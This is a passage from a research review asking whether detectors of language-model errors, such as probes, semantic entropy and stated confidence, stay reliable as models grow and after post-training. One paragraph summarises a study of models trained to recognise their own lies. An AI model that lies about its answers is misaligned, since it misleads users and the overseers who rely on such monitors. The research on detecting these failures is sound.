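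Some of the contrast comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors, since they defined associated errors by a property that right answers tend to share. But a separate experiment found a similar contrast. They trained Llama to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to answer those it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so the training did not teach it to tell associated errors from right answers.

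Some detectors work before the model has answered, so they can't be judging whether the answer is true. This is another sign that detectors pick up ignorance. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) used probes to separate questions that a model always got right from ones it always got wrong, and their best accuracy was above 85% in most setups. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the activations of Qwen2.5 7B. It predicted errors from the question alone with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.87 on four sets of questions, and adding the answer raised the score by only 0.04 to 0.07. Bhatnagar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect errors the model learned from false training data.

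Because of these differences, a probe can get better at judging statements while getting worse at catching the model's own errors. Suppose a small model has learned 40 of 100 facts correctly, 10 incorrectly and 50 not at all, while a large model has learned 80 correctly, the same 10 incorrectly and 10 not at all. Given a true and a randomly altered version of each fact, a probe picks the true one whenever the model has learned the fact correctly, and half the time otherwise. It scores 0.70 on the small model and 0.90 on the large one.

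Now suppose each model answers the 100 questions itself and gets only the known facts right. If the probe has the AUROCs that Cheang and colleagues measured on Llama, 0.93 for unknown facts and 0.69 for wrongly learned ones, its overall scores are

small model: (50 × 0.93 + 10 × 0.69) / 60 = 0.89

large model: (10 × 0.93 + 10 × 0.69) / 20 = 0.81

The example assumes that the number of wrongly learned facts stays the same and that neither kind of error becomes easier to detect. Cheang and colleagues' data give some reason to expect the mix of errors to change this way. Associated errors made up about 1% of Llama's errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular. A larger model has learned more about most subjects, so its errors may resemble a small model's errors about famous people. But they tested only two models of similar size, so this remains a guess. Studies that score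 models' own answers at several sizes could test whether the errors become easier to detect.

### Own answers at several model sizes

Bhatnagar and colleagues tested their detector on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. As model size increased, the detector's AUROC stayed about the same on WebQuestions, a set of short factual questions, and rose on MMLU-Pro, the hard multiple-choice test. WebQuestions is closer to the usual idea of hallucination, because MMLU-Pro supplies the possible answers and many of its questions require several steps of reasoning.

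Bhatnagar and colleagues also report AURAC, the average accuracy of the answers that remain as the detector rejects more and more of the least certain ones. It rose on both sets, gaining 12.7 points on MMLU-Pro between the smallest and largest model, but it depends heavily on how accurate the model is to begin with. If a detector rejects answers at random, the accuracy of the rest doesn't change, so a model that is right 40% of the time scores about 0.40 and one that is right 53% of the time scores about 0.53, a gain of 13 points with no detection. The researchers expect their method to work even better on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but the AUROC results support this on only one of the two sets.

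*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker et al., 2025) tested a detector called ConFactCheck on three sizes of Phi-3. ConFactCheck picks out the names, dates and numbers in an answer, writes a question about each, and checks whether the model gives the same fact again and with high token probability. It does not use a probe. The table gives the detector's AUC-PR, followed in brackets by the chance level, which is the share of wrong answers.

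| Phi-3 size (billions) | NQ Open | HotpotQA | WebQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 0.69 (0.65) | 0.74 (0.69) | 0.63 (0.49) |
| 7 | 0.73 (0.58) | 0.74 (0.60) | 0.62 (0.46) |
| 13 | 0.71 (0.54) | 0.76 (0.64) | 0.65 (0.50) |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that detection is similar across model sizes, and the scores do change little. But on NQ Open and HotpotQA, the detector scores only 0.04 and 0.05 above chance for the smallest model and 0.12 to 0.17 above chance for the other two, so it probably did improve between the two smaller models on these questions. It shows no clear gain from 7 to 13 billion parameters on any of the three datasets.

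In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model writes a long answer. The paper covers the widest range of model sizes and provides the most informative comparison. The probe scores how suspicious each token is, and each item gets the highest score among its tokens. The researchers labeled the training data by having Claude search the web for each item and mark whether it found support.

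The probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B were trained on the same pool of about 25,000 labelled answers from five models, and each was then tested on its own model's answers. LongFact prompts call for long factual answers, and HealthBench prompts call for medical ones. The table compares the AUROC of a linear probe with that of semantic entropy.

| Test set | Probe, 8B | Probe, 70B | Semantic entropy, 8B | Semantic entropy, 70B |
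|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.854 | 0.867 | 0.719 | 0.714 |
| HealthBench | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.654 | 0.604 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.918 | 0.948 | 0.910 | 0.810 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.845 | 0.864 | 0.852 | 0.793 |

The probe did better on the larger model in all four tests, and semantic entropy did worse. On the trivia questions, the two signals were almost level on the small model, but the probe was 0.14 ahead on the large one. A developer who compared them on the 8-billion-parameter model's trivia answers would have seen little reason to prefer the probe. These results are good evidence that the optimistic view is right about the probe and the pessimistic view is right about semantic entropy.

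How fast the probe improves with model size is less clear. The larger model is 8.75 times the size of the smaller one, and for that increase Wu and Wei's law for Qwen2.5 predicts a 38% fall in probe error. The error fell by 37% on trivia but by 9% to 12% in the other three tests, about half the 20% predicted for the slowest-improving of Wu and Wei's five model families. So the law may hold for a model's own short answers but greatly overstate the gains on long ones.

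Mistakes in the labels could also explain the slow improvement on long answers, since they limit the AUROC that even a perfect probe can reach. A human checker agreed with Claude's label in 84% of 50 cases. The two Llama models also come from different releases, so size is not the only difference between them. Even Obeso and colleagues' stronger probes, trained together with small additions to the model's weights (LoRA adapters), caught only 68% of the invented items in LongFact answers from the smaller model and 72% of those from the larger one, while wrongly flagging 10% of the genuine ones.

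### Probes that read another model's answers

Obeso and colleagues also tested each model's probe on answers written by the other models. The probe's own model processed the finished text, much as it would a supplied statement. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the probe's score on its own model's answers. So, at least for long answers full of names and dates, the probes can't depend mainly on traces of guessing that exist only in the model that wrote the answer.

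In this experiment, probes on larger models did better on all the models' answers, and every probe did better on answers from smaller models than on answers from larger ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model lacks the knowledge to confirm some of the true claims a larger model makes. That is plausible for the small models' probes, but it can't explain why the 70-billion-parameter model's probe also did better on the smaller models' answers. Larger models' false claims may be harder to distinguish from their true ones.

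A larger model makes a better detector, but it also writes answers that are harder to judge. These effects work against each other when a probe monitors its own model, which may be why the probe's net gain on long answers was so small. The better detection could also come from the LoRA adapters, which have more trainable parameters on larger models in this experiment.

Labels also transferred well between models. A probe on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model performed about as well when trained on labelled answers from Llama 3.1 8B as when trained on the Mistral model's own, with differences of at most 0.02. Labelling long answers is expensive, so reusing labels from a cheaper model would save an operator considerable money. The operator would still need some labels from the new model to test the probe.

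### Carrying a detector to new subjects

Researchers can label answers in only a few subjects, while users ask about many more. Vaddi and Vaddi's detectors had an average AUROC of 0.78 within a domain but 0.56 in the others, which would make them almost useless outside the subjects they were trained on. Transfer was better between some domains. Detectors trained on law scored 0.70 on science, and those trained on science scored 0.72 on law. Between other domains, detectors did worse than chance, and on one model a detector trained on computer code scored 0.21 on moral questions.

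If larger models represent truth more uniformly, the loss should shrink as models grow. Vaddi and Vaddi's five models show no such trend.

| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Loss of AUROC in new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Phi-3.5 | 3.8 | 0.29 |
| Nemotron-Mini | 4 | 0.20 |
| Mistral | 7 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0.16 |

The largest model lost the least, but the second largest lost more than two of the three smaller ones did. The models come from five different families and their sizes are within a factor of three, so the comparison could easily miss a real effect of size.

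The type of detector may explain part of the loss. Each classifier selected from between 322,000 and 917,000 units using about 1,000 questions, which makes it easy to find units that happen to fit one dataset. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained classifiers with different random seeds, the sets of selected units had an average overlap of 0.47, where 1 means identical sets.

Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector, which reads a whole layer, transferred much better. On Qwen2.5 7B, it mostly scored between 0.75 and 0.93 on question sets it wasn't trained on. Those sets differ less than Vaddi and Vaddi's domains do, as all four test knowledge and three ask for short factual answers. Format can matter as much as subject. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, however many short examples the researchers added.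 On short answers, probes trained on long ones scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones.

*Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024) attributes poor transfer to activations mixing information about truth with details of the subject. It proposes adding a question such as "Is the above statement correct?" after the text, so that the activations the detector reads represent truth more directly.

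Lie detection provides some evidence that larger models transfer better, although it comes from asking the model rather than training a detector. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Qwen3 235B, with no such training, scored 0.98 to 0.99 when asked whether a lie had occurred. However, Hopkins and colleagues counted an answer as a lie only if it contradicted what the model said when asked neutrally, so the model usually had the right information. When a model makes an honest error, that information is missing or wrong, so there is no such contradiction to detect.

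Obeso and colleagues again provide the widest comparison for honest errors. On both Llama models, their linear probe scored within 0.01 of its LongFact result on HealthBench and MATH, even though the training data included no questions from either set. The loss from switching datasets was so small that a larger model could hardly reduce it.

### Scoring the same probe on both kinds of data

To settle the disagreement between the first two views, researchers could run the same type of probe on the same models and score it on both supplied statements and the models' own answers. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) came close to this test in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*. They trained probes of the same design on eight models with 7 to 47 billion parameters, including base and post-trained versions. One set of probes judged supplied statements, half of them false, such as "Victor Hugo was born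 in China". The other set predicted whether the model would answer a question correctly. Probes were the most reliable of the methods they compared.

The design cannot show whether a probe that judges statements also catches a model's own errors, for three reasons. First, the statements and the questions came from different datasets. Second, the probes for the model's own answers read only the question, so they could detect a lack of knowledge but could not judge an answer. Third, the scores were areas under the precision-recall curve, with true statements and right answers as the positive class. Chance level was 0.50 for the statements and between about 0.11 and 0.27 for the answers, depending on the model, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

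A cleaner experiment would use one set of questions and one family of models whose sizes span at least a factor of ten. For each question, the researchers would record the model's own answer and prepare the true answer and a randomly chosen false one. They would train one probe on the supplied answers and another on the model's own, then test each on both kinds of answer and report the AUROC at every model size. Under either view, the probes' error on supplied answers should fall as models grow. Their error on the model's own answers should fall at roughly the same rate if the optimistic view is right, and stay level or rise if the pessimistic view is right.

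A third test set, made up of plausible false answers, would help explain any difference. Servedio and colleagues devised a way to choose these by favouring false answers to which the model assigns a high probability. If a probe does well on random falsehoods but poorly on plausible ones, the random swaps made the original test too easy. If it does well on plausible falsehoods but still misses the model's own errors, the likelier cause is something about the facts the model gets wrong. The researchers should also report associated and unassociated errors separately, because a change in their proportions could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the probe.

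## What RLHF and other post-training do to the signals

Operators monitor post-trained models, but much of the evidence on how model size affects the signals, including the scaling laws for probes, comes from base models. Post-training could shift a signal's scores but preserve how they rank answers, in which case a new threshold is enough. It could also destroy the ranking. Most studies of post-training measure calibration, which can get worse in either case, so their results often don't show whether a detector would still work.

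### Why predicting text leaves a base model calibrated

A base model is trained only to predict the next token, so it is not obvious why it should be calibrated over the meanings of whole answers. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this calibration through the training loss, the penalty that training reduces. For each piece of text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it.

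Suppose that on a certain set of questions a model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite answer, counting every wording of that answer, and the favourite is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of all those wordings until they add up to 60% would reduce the loss. The part of the average loss that changes is

before: −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

after: −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

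Pretraining favors adjustments that reduce loss, so a well-trained base model should already have made this one. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. The rest of their argument assumes that training finds every adjustment that is easy for the model to learn, for which they have only partial proofs.

An adjustment is easy only if the model can estimate, before its first word, how its answers will be distributed. A model can plausibly do this for "What is the capital of France?", but it is much less plausible for a mathematics problem that takes ten steps. To test this, the researchers trained a small add-on to five Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The add-on had to predict the distribution of the model's final answers to school mathematics problems from the question alone.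 Where the add-on predicted well, the model was also well calibrated. The worst cases were models that wrote out their reasoning first, and the smallest model when it answered in full sentences.

The theory does not depend on model size, and the measurements are consistent with that. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, and their calibration error did not correlate with their accuracy. Earlier studies that found calibration improving with size mostly used multiple-choice questions and the probability of a single token. For sampled answers from base models, a small model's calibration seems to be a fair guide to a large model's.

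The theory covers only questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, whose questions are built around common misconceptions. A model that predicts text well learns how often people write each answer, and on these questions people often write the wrong one.

### How each kind of post-training changes calibration

Reinforcement learning removes the incentive to stay calibrated. Suppose one answer to some type of question is right 60% of the time and another is right the other 40%. A model that gives them in those proportions is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a model that always gives the first answer is right 60% of the time and so earns more reward. The second model's sampled confidence is 100%, but its accuracy is 60%. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (*Just Ask for Calibration*, 2023) blamed this kind of incentive for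 the overconfidence of models trained with RLHF.

The clearest comparison of training methods comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who tested three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits their theory because, unlike DPO, supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict text. Many of the other post-trained models they tested were overconfident, but most had been through several kinds of training, so it is unclear which kind was responsible.

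Step-by-step reasoning, by contrast, made base models underconfident on mathematics problems. On school problems, their most common final answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples because the reasoning went wrong in many different ways. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on the school problems, but they were overconfident on the competition problems. Frontier assistants combine reinforcement learning with long reasoning, so even the direction of their miscalibration is hard to predict from a small base model.

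OpenAI documented the effect of RLHF on calibration in its GPT-4 technical report, but few developers have published similar results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

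Tian and colleagues confirmed that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's probabilities. They also found that asking the model to state its confidence as a number partly remedied this. The table compares stated confidence on TriviaQA with sampled confidence, the share of ten answers that agreed with the most common one. The last two columns show the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the least confident ones are rejected, so higher is better.

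| Model | Calibration error, sampled | Calibration error, stated | Accuracy after rejection, sampled | Accuracy after rejection, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

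Stated confidence was better calibrated on all five models, but it was clearly the better guide to which answers to reject on none of them. On Claude 1 and Llama 2 it was considerably worse. An operator who chose a signal by its calibration error would have picked the weaker detector for both. (The two methods also produce slightly different answers, which affects the last two columns.)

Tian and colleagues then tried to correct the confidences with temperature scaling, which raises every confidence to the same fitted power. On science questions, this cut the error of GPT-4's stated confidence from 0.201 to 0.084 without changing the order of the answers, so much of the error was a systematic shift in the confidence values. The error of sampled confidence fell less, from 0.219 to 0.165. A likely reason is that when all ten samples agree, the confidence is exactly 1, and 1 raised to any power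 is still 1.

### Six pairs of base and post-trained models

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, June 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six newer models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. The average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.19 with post-training alone, and to 0.22 with the addition of the chat format, which marks each part of the text as coming from the user or the assistant.

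The last column of the next table, which is not in the paper, shows the error a model with the same accuracy would have if it were completely certain of every answer.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained, in chat format | If always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
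| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

In every family, the larger post-trained model has a much lower calibration error than the smaller one, mostly because it is more accurate. The gap is therefore weak evidence that size itself protects calibration. The more questions a model gets right, the less calibration error overconfidence can cause. Both Gemma models are close to that limit, and the larger one has a lower error because it is more accurate. Both Llama models have a little over half of the maximum error. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that calibration error in their overconfident models had little relation to accuracy beyond this limit. The differences between families are larger and harder to explain by accuracy, and they probably reflect how each developer trained its models.

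Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues that named instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes of miscalibration. This seems to conflict with the Mistral comparison, in which supervised fine-tuning did little harm. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning calibrates a model to its training examples. If another model wrote those examples, all in the same confident tone, matching them well would not guarantee that the fine-tuned model was calibrated to the facts.

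### Higher confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

The chat format also had an effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with one of its four possible answers and asked how likely that answer was to be right. One version of the prompt put the answer in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, and the other put the same answer in the user's turn.

The models were more confident in an answer when it seemed to be their own. Their confidence rose by an average of 16 percentage points when measured by P(True), 18 when stated as a percentage and 27 on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with increases of 8, 11 and 22 points. The six open-weight models also showed it, on average, on school mathematics, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without the answer options.

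Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having written an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers. However, in the multiple-choice test the researchers inserted all four options into the assistant's turn, and the model would have chosen at most one of them. The wording also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer". The experiment therefore shows that presentation affects confidence, but the effect could be larger or smaller for answers the model chose itself.

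The same design explains an apparent conflict with Tian and colleagues. In this study, stated percentages were much worse calibrated than token probabilities, with an average error of 0.61 compared with 0.22 for the post-trained models. But the models had to rate three wrong options for every right one, and they rated most of them highly. When the four options were presented as the models' own, their confidences added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method, even though only one option could be right. Tian and colleagues asked only about answers that the model had proposed, which were right far more often.

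If confidence rises equally for right and wrong answers, their ranking survives and the operator only needs a higher detection threshold. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration and average confidence, not AUROC, but they found that some wrong answers that got close to 0% confidence when they came from the user got up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own. Right answers that already have high confidence can't rise that much, so the gap between right and wrong probably narrows, which could make errors harder to detect.

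A simple remedy is to copy the model's answer into a new user message and ask about it there. This lowered the average calibration error by 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for stated percentages and 0.26 for the verbal scale, and it works on closed models.

### Fewer different answers

If post-training makes a model give the same answer every time, there is no sample dispersion to measure. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, argues that this happens often enough to make semantic entropy unreliable. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions, grouped similar answers, and counted the questions on which all ten fell into one group.

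| Model | Questions with a single group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, post-trained | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| The same, with supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| The same, with DPO as well (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
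| The same, with supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| The same, with DPO and reinforcement learning (Tulu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Post-training severely reduced the variety of Qwen's answers. The other models lost much less, and the final stage of Tulu 3 restored some of the variety that fine-tuning had removed. Qwen is also the largest model in the table and comes from a different developer than the others, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of the training recipe.

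Liu attributes the loss to DPO, but the evidence from the Mistral versions is weaker than that suggests. The rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is a difference of five questions, and fine-tuning reduced the average number of groups by about as much as DPO did.

The share of questions whose answers all fall into one group also depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. Liu's main method groups answers that share enough pairs of neighbouring letters, which measures wording more than meaning. Kuhn and colleagues' method, which is normally used for semantic entropy, compares meaning by checking whether each answer implies the other. When Liu applied a version of it to the post-trained Qwen model's answers to the same 200 questions, only 6% to 9% had a single group, depending on the model that did the checking. A third method, which compares numerical representations of the answers, gave 79% on the full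 set of 790 questions, compared with 40% for letter pairs. Liu describes the letter-pair figures as conservative, but they are three to five times as high as those from Kuhn and colleagues' method.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Liu reports that the share of single-group questions rises from 28% to 55% as the similarity required for grouping increases from 0.3 to 0.5. A stricter requirement can only split groups, so the share should fall. For the post-trained Mistral model, the share is 1.0% at a required similarity of 0.4, but 63% at 0.6 in a later check on 30 questions. In that check, storing the model at 8 bits per parameter instead of 4 lowered the share to 27%. The drop in the variety of Qwen's answers is too large for these problems to explain, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

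Answer length also affects the grouping. Liu tested the post-trained Qwen model on 50 of the questions with two length limits. The model's answers formed a single group on 16 questions when they were cut off at 40 tokens, but on only 4 when the limit was 200. Longer answers have more room for differences in wording, so part of this drop comes from wording rather than meaning.

### Whether repeated answers defeat semantic entropy

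Liu reports that semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on questions whose sampled answers all fall into one semantic group. This follows from the definition, because the entropy is 0 for all of those questions. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is therefore a tie, which AUROC counts as half.

A detector can still be useful overall when its AUROC is 0.5 on questions where the model repeats a single answer. Suppose a model repeats a single answer on 40 of 100 questions and gets 30 of them right. On the other 60, its answers vary and it gets 20 right. A crude detector flags an answer only if the samples vary. Of the 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, it orders 40 × 30 = 1,200 correctly and 10 × 20 = 200 incorrectly, and 1,100 are ties. Its AUROC is (1,200 + 550) / 2,500 = 0.70, although it cannot rank answers within either group. Repetition removes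 the signal entirely only if repeated answers are no more likely to be right than varied ones.

That may well be close to the truth on TruthfulQA, because a model that has learned a popular misconception will tend to repeat it. But semantic entropy with letter-pair grouping had an AUROC of 0.55 over all 790 questions and only 0.57 on those where the answers varied, so repetition can't be the main reason for the poor result. Most confidence signals do poorly on this benchmark, whether or not the model repeats its answers. Token entropy, the average uncertainty over the next token in a single answer, was only slightly better, at 0.60.

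The base model's variety might not have helped either. Its ten answers fell into more than nine groups on average, and its average entropy was 2.16 nats out of a possible 2.30. When almost every question has close to the maximum entropy, the detector has little basis for ranking them. Liu's comparison of the two models shows a change in variety but doesn't establish a loss of detection.

Semantic entropy can still work well on ordinary factual questions after post-training. Obeso and colleagues tested it on two post-trained Llama models, and its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.81 for the larger model and higher for the smaller one.

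Liu also found that DPO reduced token entropy less than it reduced the variety of answers. In the Mistral versions, token entropy fell by about a third, from 1.18 nats in the base model to 0.78 after DPO. How well it separates right answers from wrong ones depends on the task. On school mathematics, token entropy detected the post-trained Qwen model's errors with an AUROC of about 0.72. Answer length alone scored 0.85, because the model tended to write more when it got a problem wrong.

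The most useful idea in Liu's paper may be measuring the share of questions on which a model repeats one answer. An operator can do this with only a few hundred questions and without knowing which answers are right. If the share is high on the kind of question the model will face, semantic entropy is a poor choice for that model.

### Probes on post-trained models

Wu and Wei found that post-training mostly made probes more accurate, although it changes the activations as well as the output and so could have made them worse. They trained simple linear probes on the post-trained versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models, using up to 100,000 labelled true and false statements. With 100,000 labels, the probe error at every model size was between 0.60 and 0.87 times the error on the base model.

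Error also fell slightly faster with model size on the post-trained models, with an exponent of 0.30 compared with 0.27 for the base models. The formulas fitted to the base models overestimated error on the post-trained ones in all 56 combinations of model size and number of labels, by an average of 0.084. A developer who planned a monitor from base-model results would therefore have got a better probe than expected. When refitted to the smaller post-trained models, the size formula predicted error at the next size to within 0.02 in all four tests.

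OLMo-3's developers release the model after each stage of training, so we can see when the improvement occurs. The table gives the probe error with a million labels and with a thousand.

| Model | Base, million labels | Post-trained, million labels | Base, thousand labels | Post-trained, thousand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.111 | 0.096 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.16 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0.072 | 0.062 | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.11 |

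With a million labels, the probe's scores on the model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after the final stage were within 0.002 of each other. Nearly all of the gain came with supervised fine-tuning, and preference training, which damaged calibration in Mistral, did not hurt the probe's performance.

The test's format may partly explain the gain. Wu and Wei presented each statement as a user's message in a chat, to base and post-trained models alike. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to read that format, so the base models may have been at a disadvantage. This would also explain why the gain came with supervised fine-tuning and why it was largest with few labels.

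Two newer post-trained models, Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.6 27B, break the pattern slightly. Their probe errors were 0.036 and 0.037, compared with 0.032 predicted for a Qwen3.5 base model of that size. The prediction comes from a fitted curve, not a measured base model, and individual models often differ from their curve by more than this. The safest reading is that post-training left these probes about as good as before.

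Each of these probes was trained on the same model it was tested on, so the results do not show that an operator could keep using a base model's probe after post-training. They also concern statements that the researchers supplied. For a model's own answers, the best evidence is again from Obeso and colleagues, whose linear probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.95 on two post-trained Llama models. They did not test the base versions, so their results do not show how post-training changed the signal, but it was still strong afterward.

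### Training that rewards calibration

If the choice of reward causes the damage, a different reward might repair it. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three post-trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Its method, CSR, has the model answer each training question eight times. A right answer earns 1 point and a second reward equal to the share of the other seven answers that agree with it. A wrong answer earns only a second reward, equal to the share that disagree with it. This encourages the model to repeat right answers and vary wrong ones.

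Suppose five of the eight answers are right and agree, and the other three are wrong. Each right answer agrees with four of the other seven, so it earns 4/7, or 0.57, on top of its point for correctness. If the three wrong answers are identical, each disagrees with five of the other seven and earns 5/7, or 0.71. If they are all different, each earns 1. A reward for correctness alone would give the wrong answers nothing in either case, so it does not discourage a model from repeating the same mistake.

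Yu and colleagues trained on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and tested on HotpotQA and three other sets. They compared CSR with ordinary reinforcement learning for correctness and with RLCR and Rewarding Doubt, two methods that reward accurate stated confidence. The table gives calibration error and then AUROC, averaged over the four sets.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
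|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original post-training | 0.17, 0.75 | 0.26, 0.79 | 0.20, 0.74 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.19, 0.77 | 0.26, 0.78 | 0.21, 0.75 |
| Rewarding Doubt (stated confidence) | 0.20, 0.78 | 0.12, 0.76 | 0.13, 0.80 |
| RLCR (stated confidence) | 0.16, 0.70 | 0.20, 0.70 | 0.18, 0.68 |
| CSR (agreement between answers) | 0.11, 0.83 | 0.11, 0.87 | 0.13, 0.80 |

CSR improved both measures on all three models, including on question sets not used in training. On TriviaQA, for example, the AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.90 on Llama. The improvement also held with four other measures of agreement in place of semantic entropy, so it comes from the answers and is not specific to one formula.

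Ordinary reinforcement learning for correctness changed little in either direction. This is evidence against the idea that all such training ruins the signals, although the run was short and the models had already been through post-training. RLCR lowered both calibration error and AUROC on every model, which again shows that calibration can improve while detection gets worse.

The comparison between CSR and the two stated-confidence methods is not quite fair. For the methods that use sampling, Yu and colleagues counted a question as answered correctly if at least half of 16 samples were right. A question with widely scattered answers therefore almost always counts as wrong and also has high entropy, so the detector and the labels agree partly because of the scoring rule. The stated-confidence methods don't get this built-in agreement because Yu and colleagues scored them on a single answer.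 The comparison between CSR and the original models is more trustworthy because it uses the same rule for both, but the rule may still favour CSR, which trains models to scatter their wrong answers.

CSR also raises accuracy less than training for correctness alone. On HotpotQA, Llama was right 19% of the time before the extra training, 31% after training for correctness alone and 27% after CSR. The weighting of the two rewards may be part of the reason. Towards the end of training, the second reward counts 1.2 times as much as the reward for correctness. If only one of the eight answers is right and all the others differ, the right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer earns 1.2, so the model learns to avoid a right answer that it rarely gives. When the researchers removed the reward for correctness, accuracy fell to about 3%.

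Even so, these results matter for the pessimistic view because CSR reduces the incentive to make self-consistent errors, the main kind that sample dispersion misses. The results don't show whether CSR works on much larger models, and only a developer can use it because it requires retraining the model.

### Which signals survive best

Probes hold up better than other signals after post-training. When trained on new labels from the post-trained model, they are about as accurate as on the base model, and often more accurate. The training stages that most harm calibration don't seem to affect them.

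Stated confidence is a reasonable second choice, and often the most practical one for a closed model. The stated numbers are too high, but rescaling corrects much of that, and presenting the answer to the model as the user's removes some of the bias. Sample dispersion is less dependable because it depends heavily on how the developer post-trained the model. Post-training barely weakens it on a model like Tulu 3, but on one like Qwen3 14B it may fail on a sizeable minority of short factual questions. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, the failure can't be corrected afterwards, as a shifted threshold can.

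Post-training damages the calibration of a base model's sampled answers more than it damages the other signals, even though this calibration varies least with model size. A developer could confirm it on base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and still not know how likely an answer is to be correct when 70% of samples from the assistant built on the largest model agree on it.

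## How error rates and faulty labels distort comparisons between sizes

A larger model gives fewer wrong answers to the same questions. This changes several common measures of a detector, even if the detector separates right answers from wrong ones as well as it did on the smaller model. It also makes every measure more sensitive to labelling mistakes, because when real errors are rare, a larger share of the answers labelled wrong are actually right. Either effect can be mistaken for a change in the signal.

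### The same detector at two error rates

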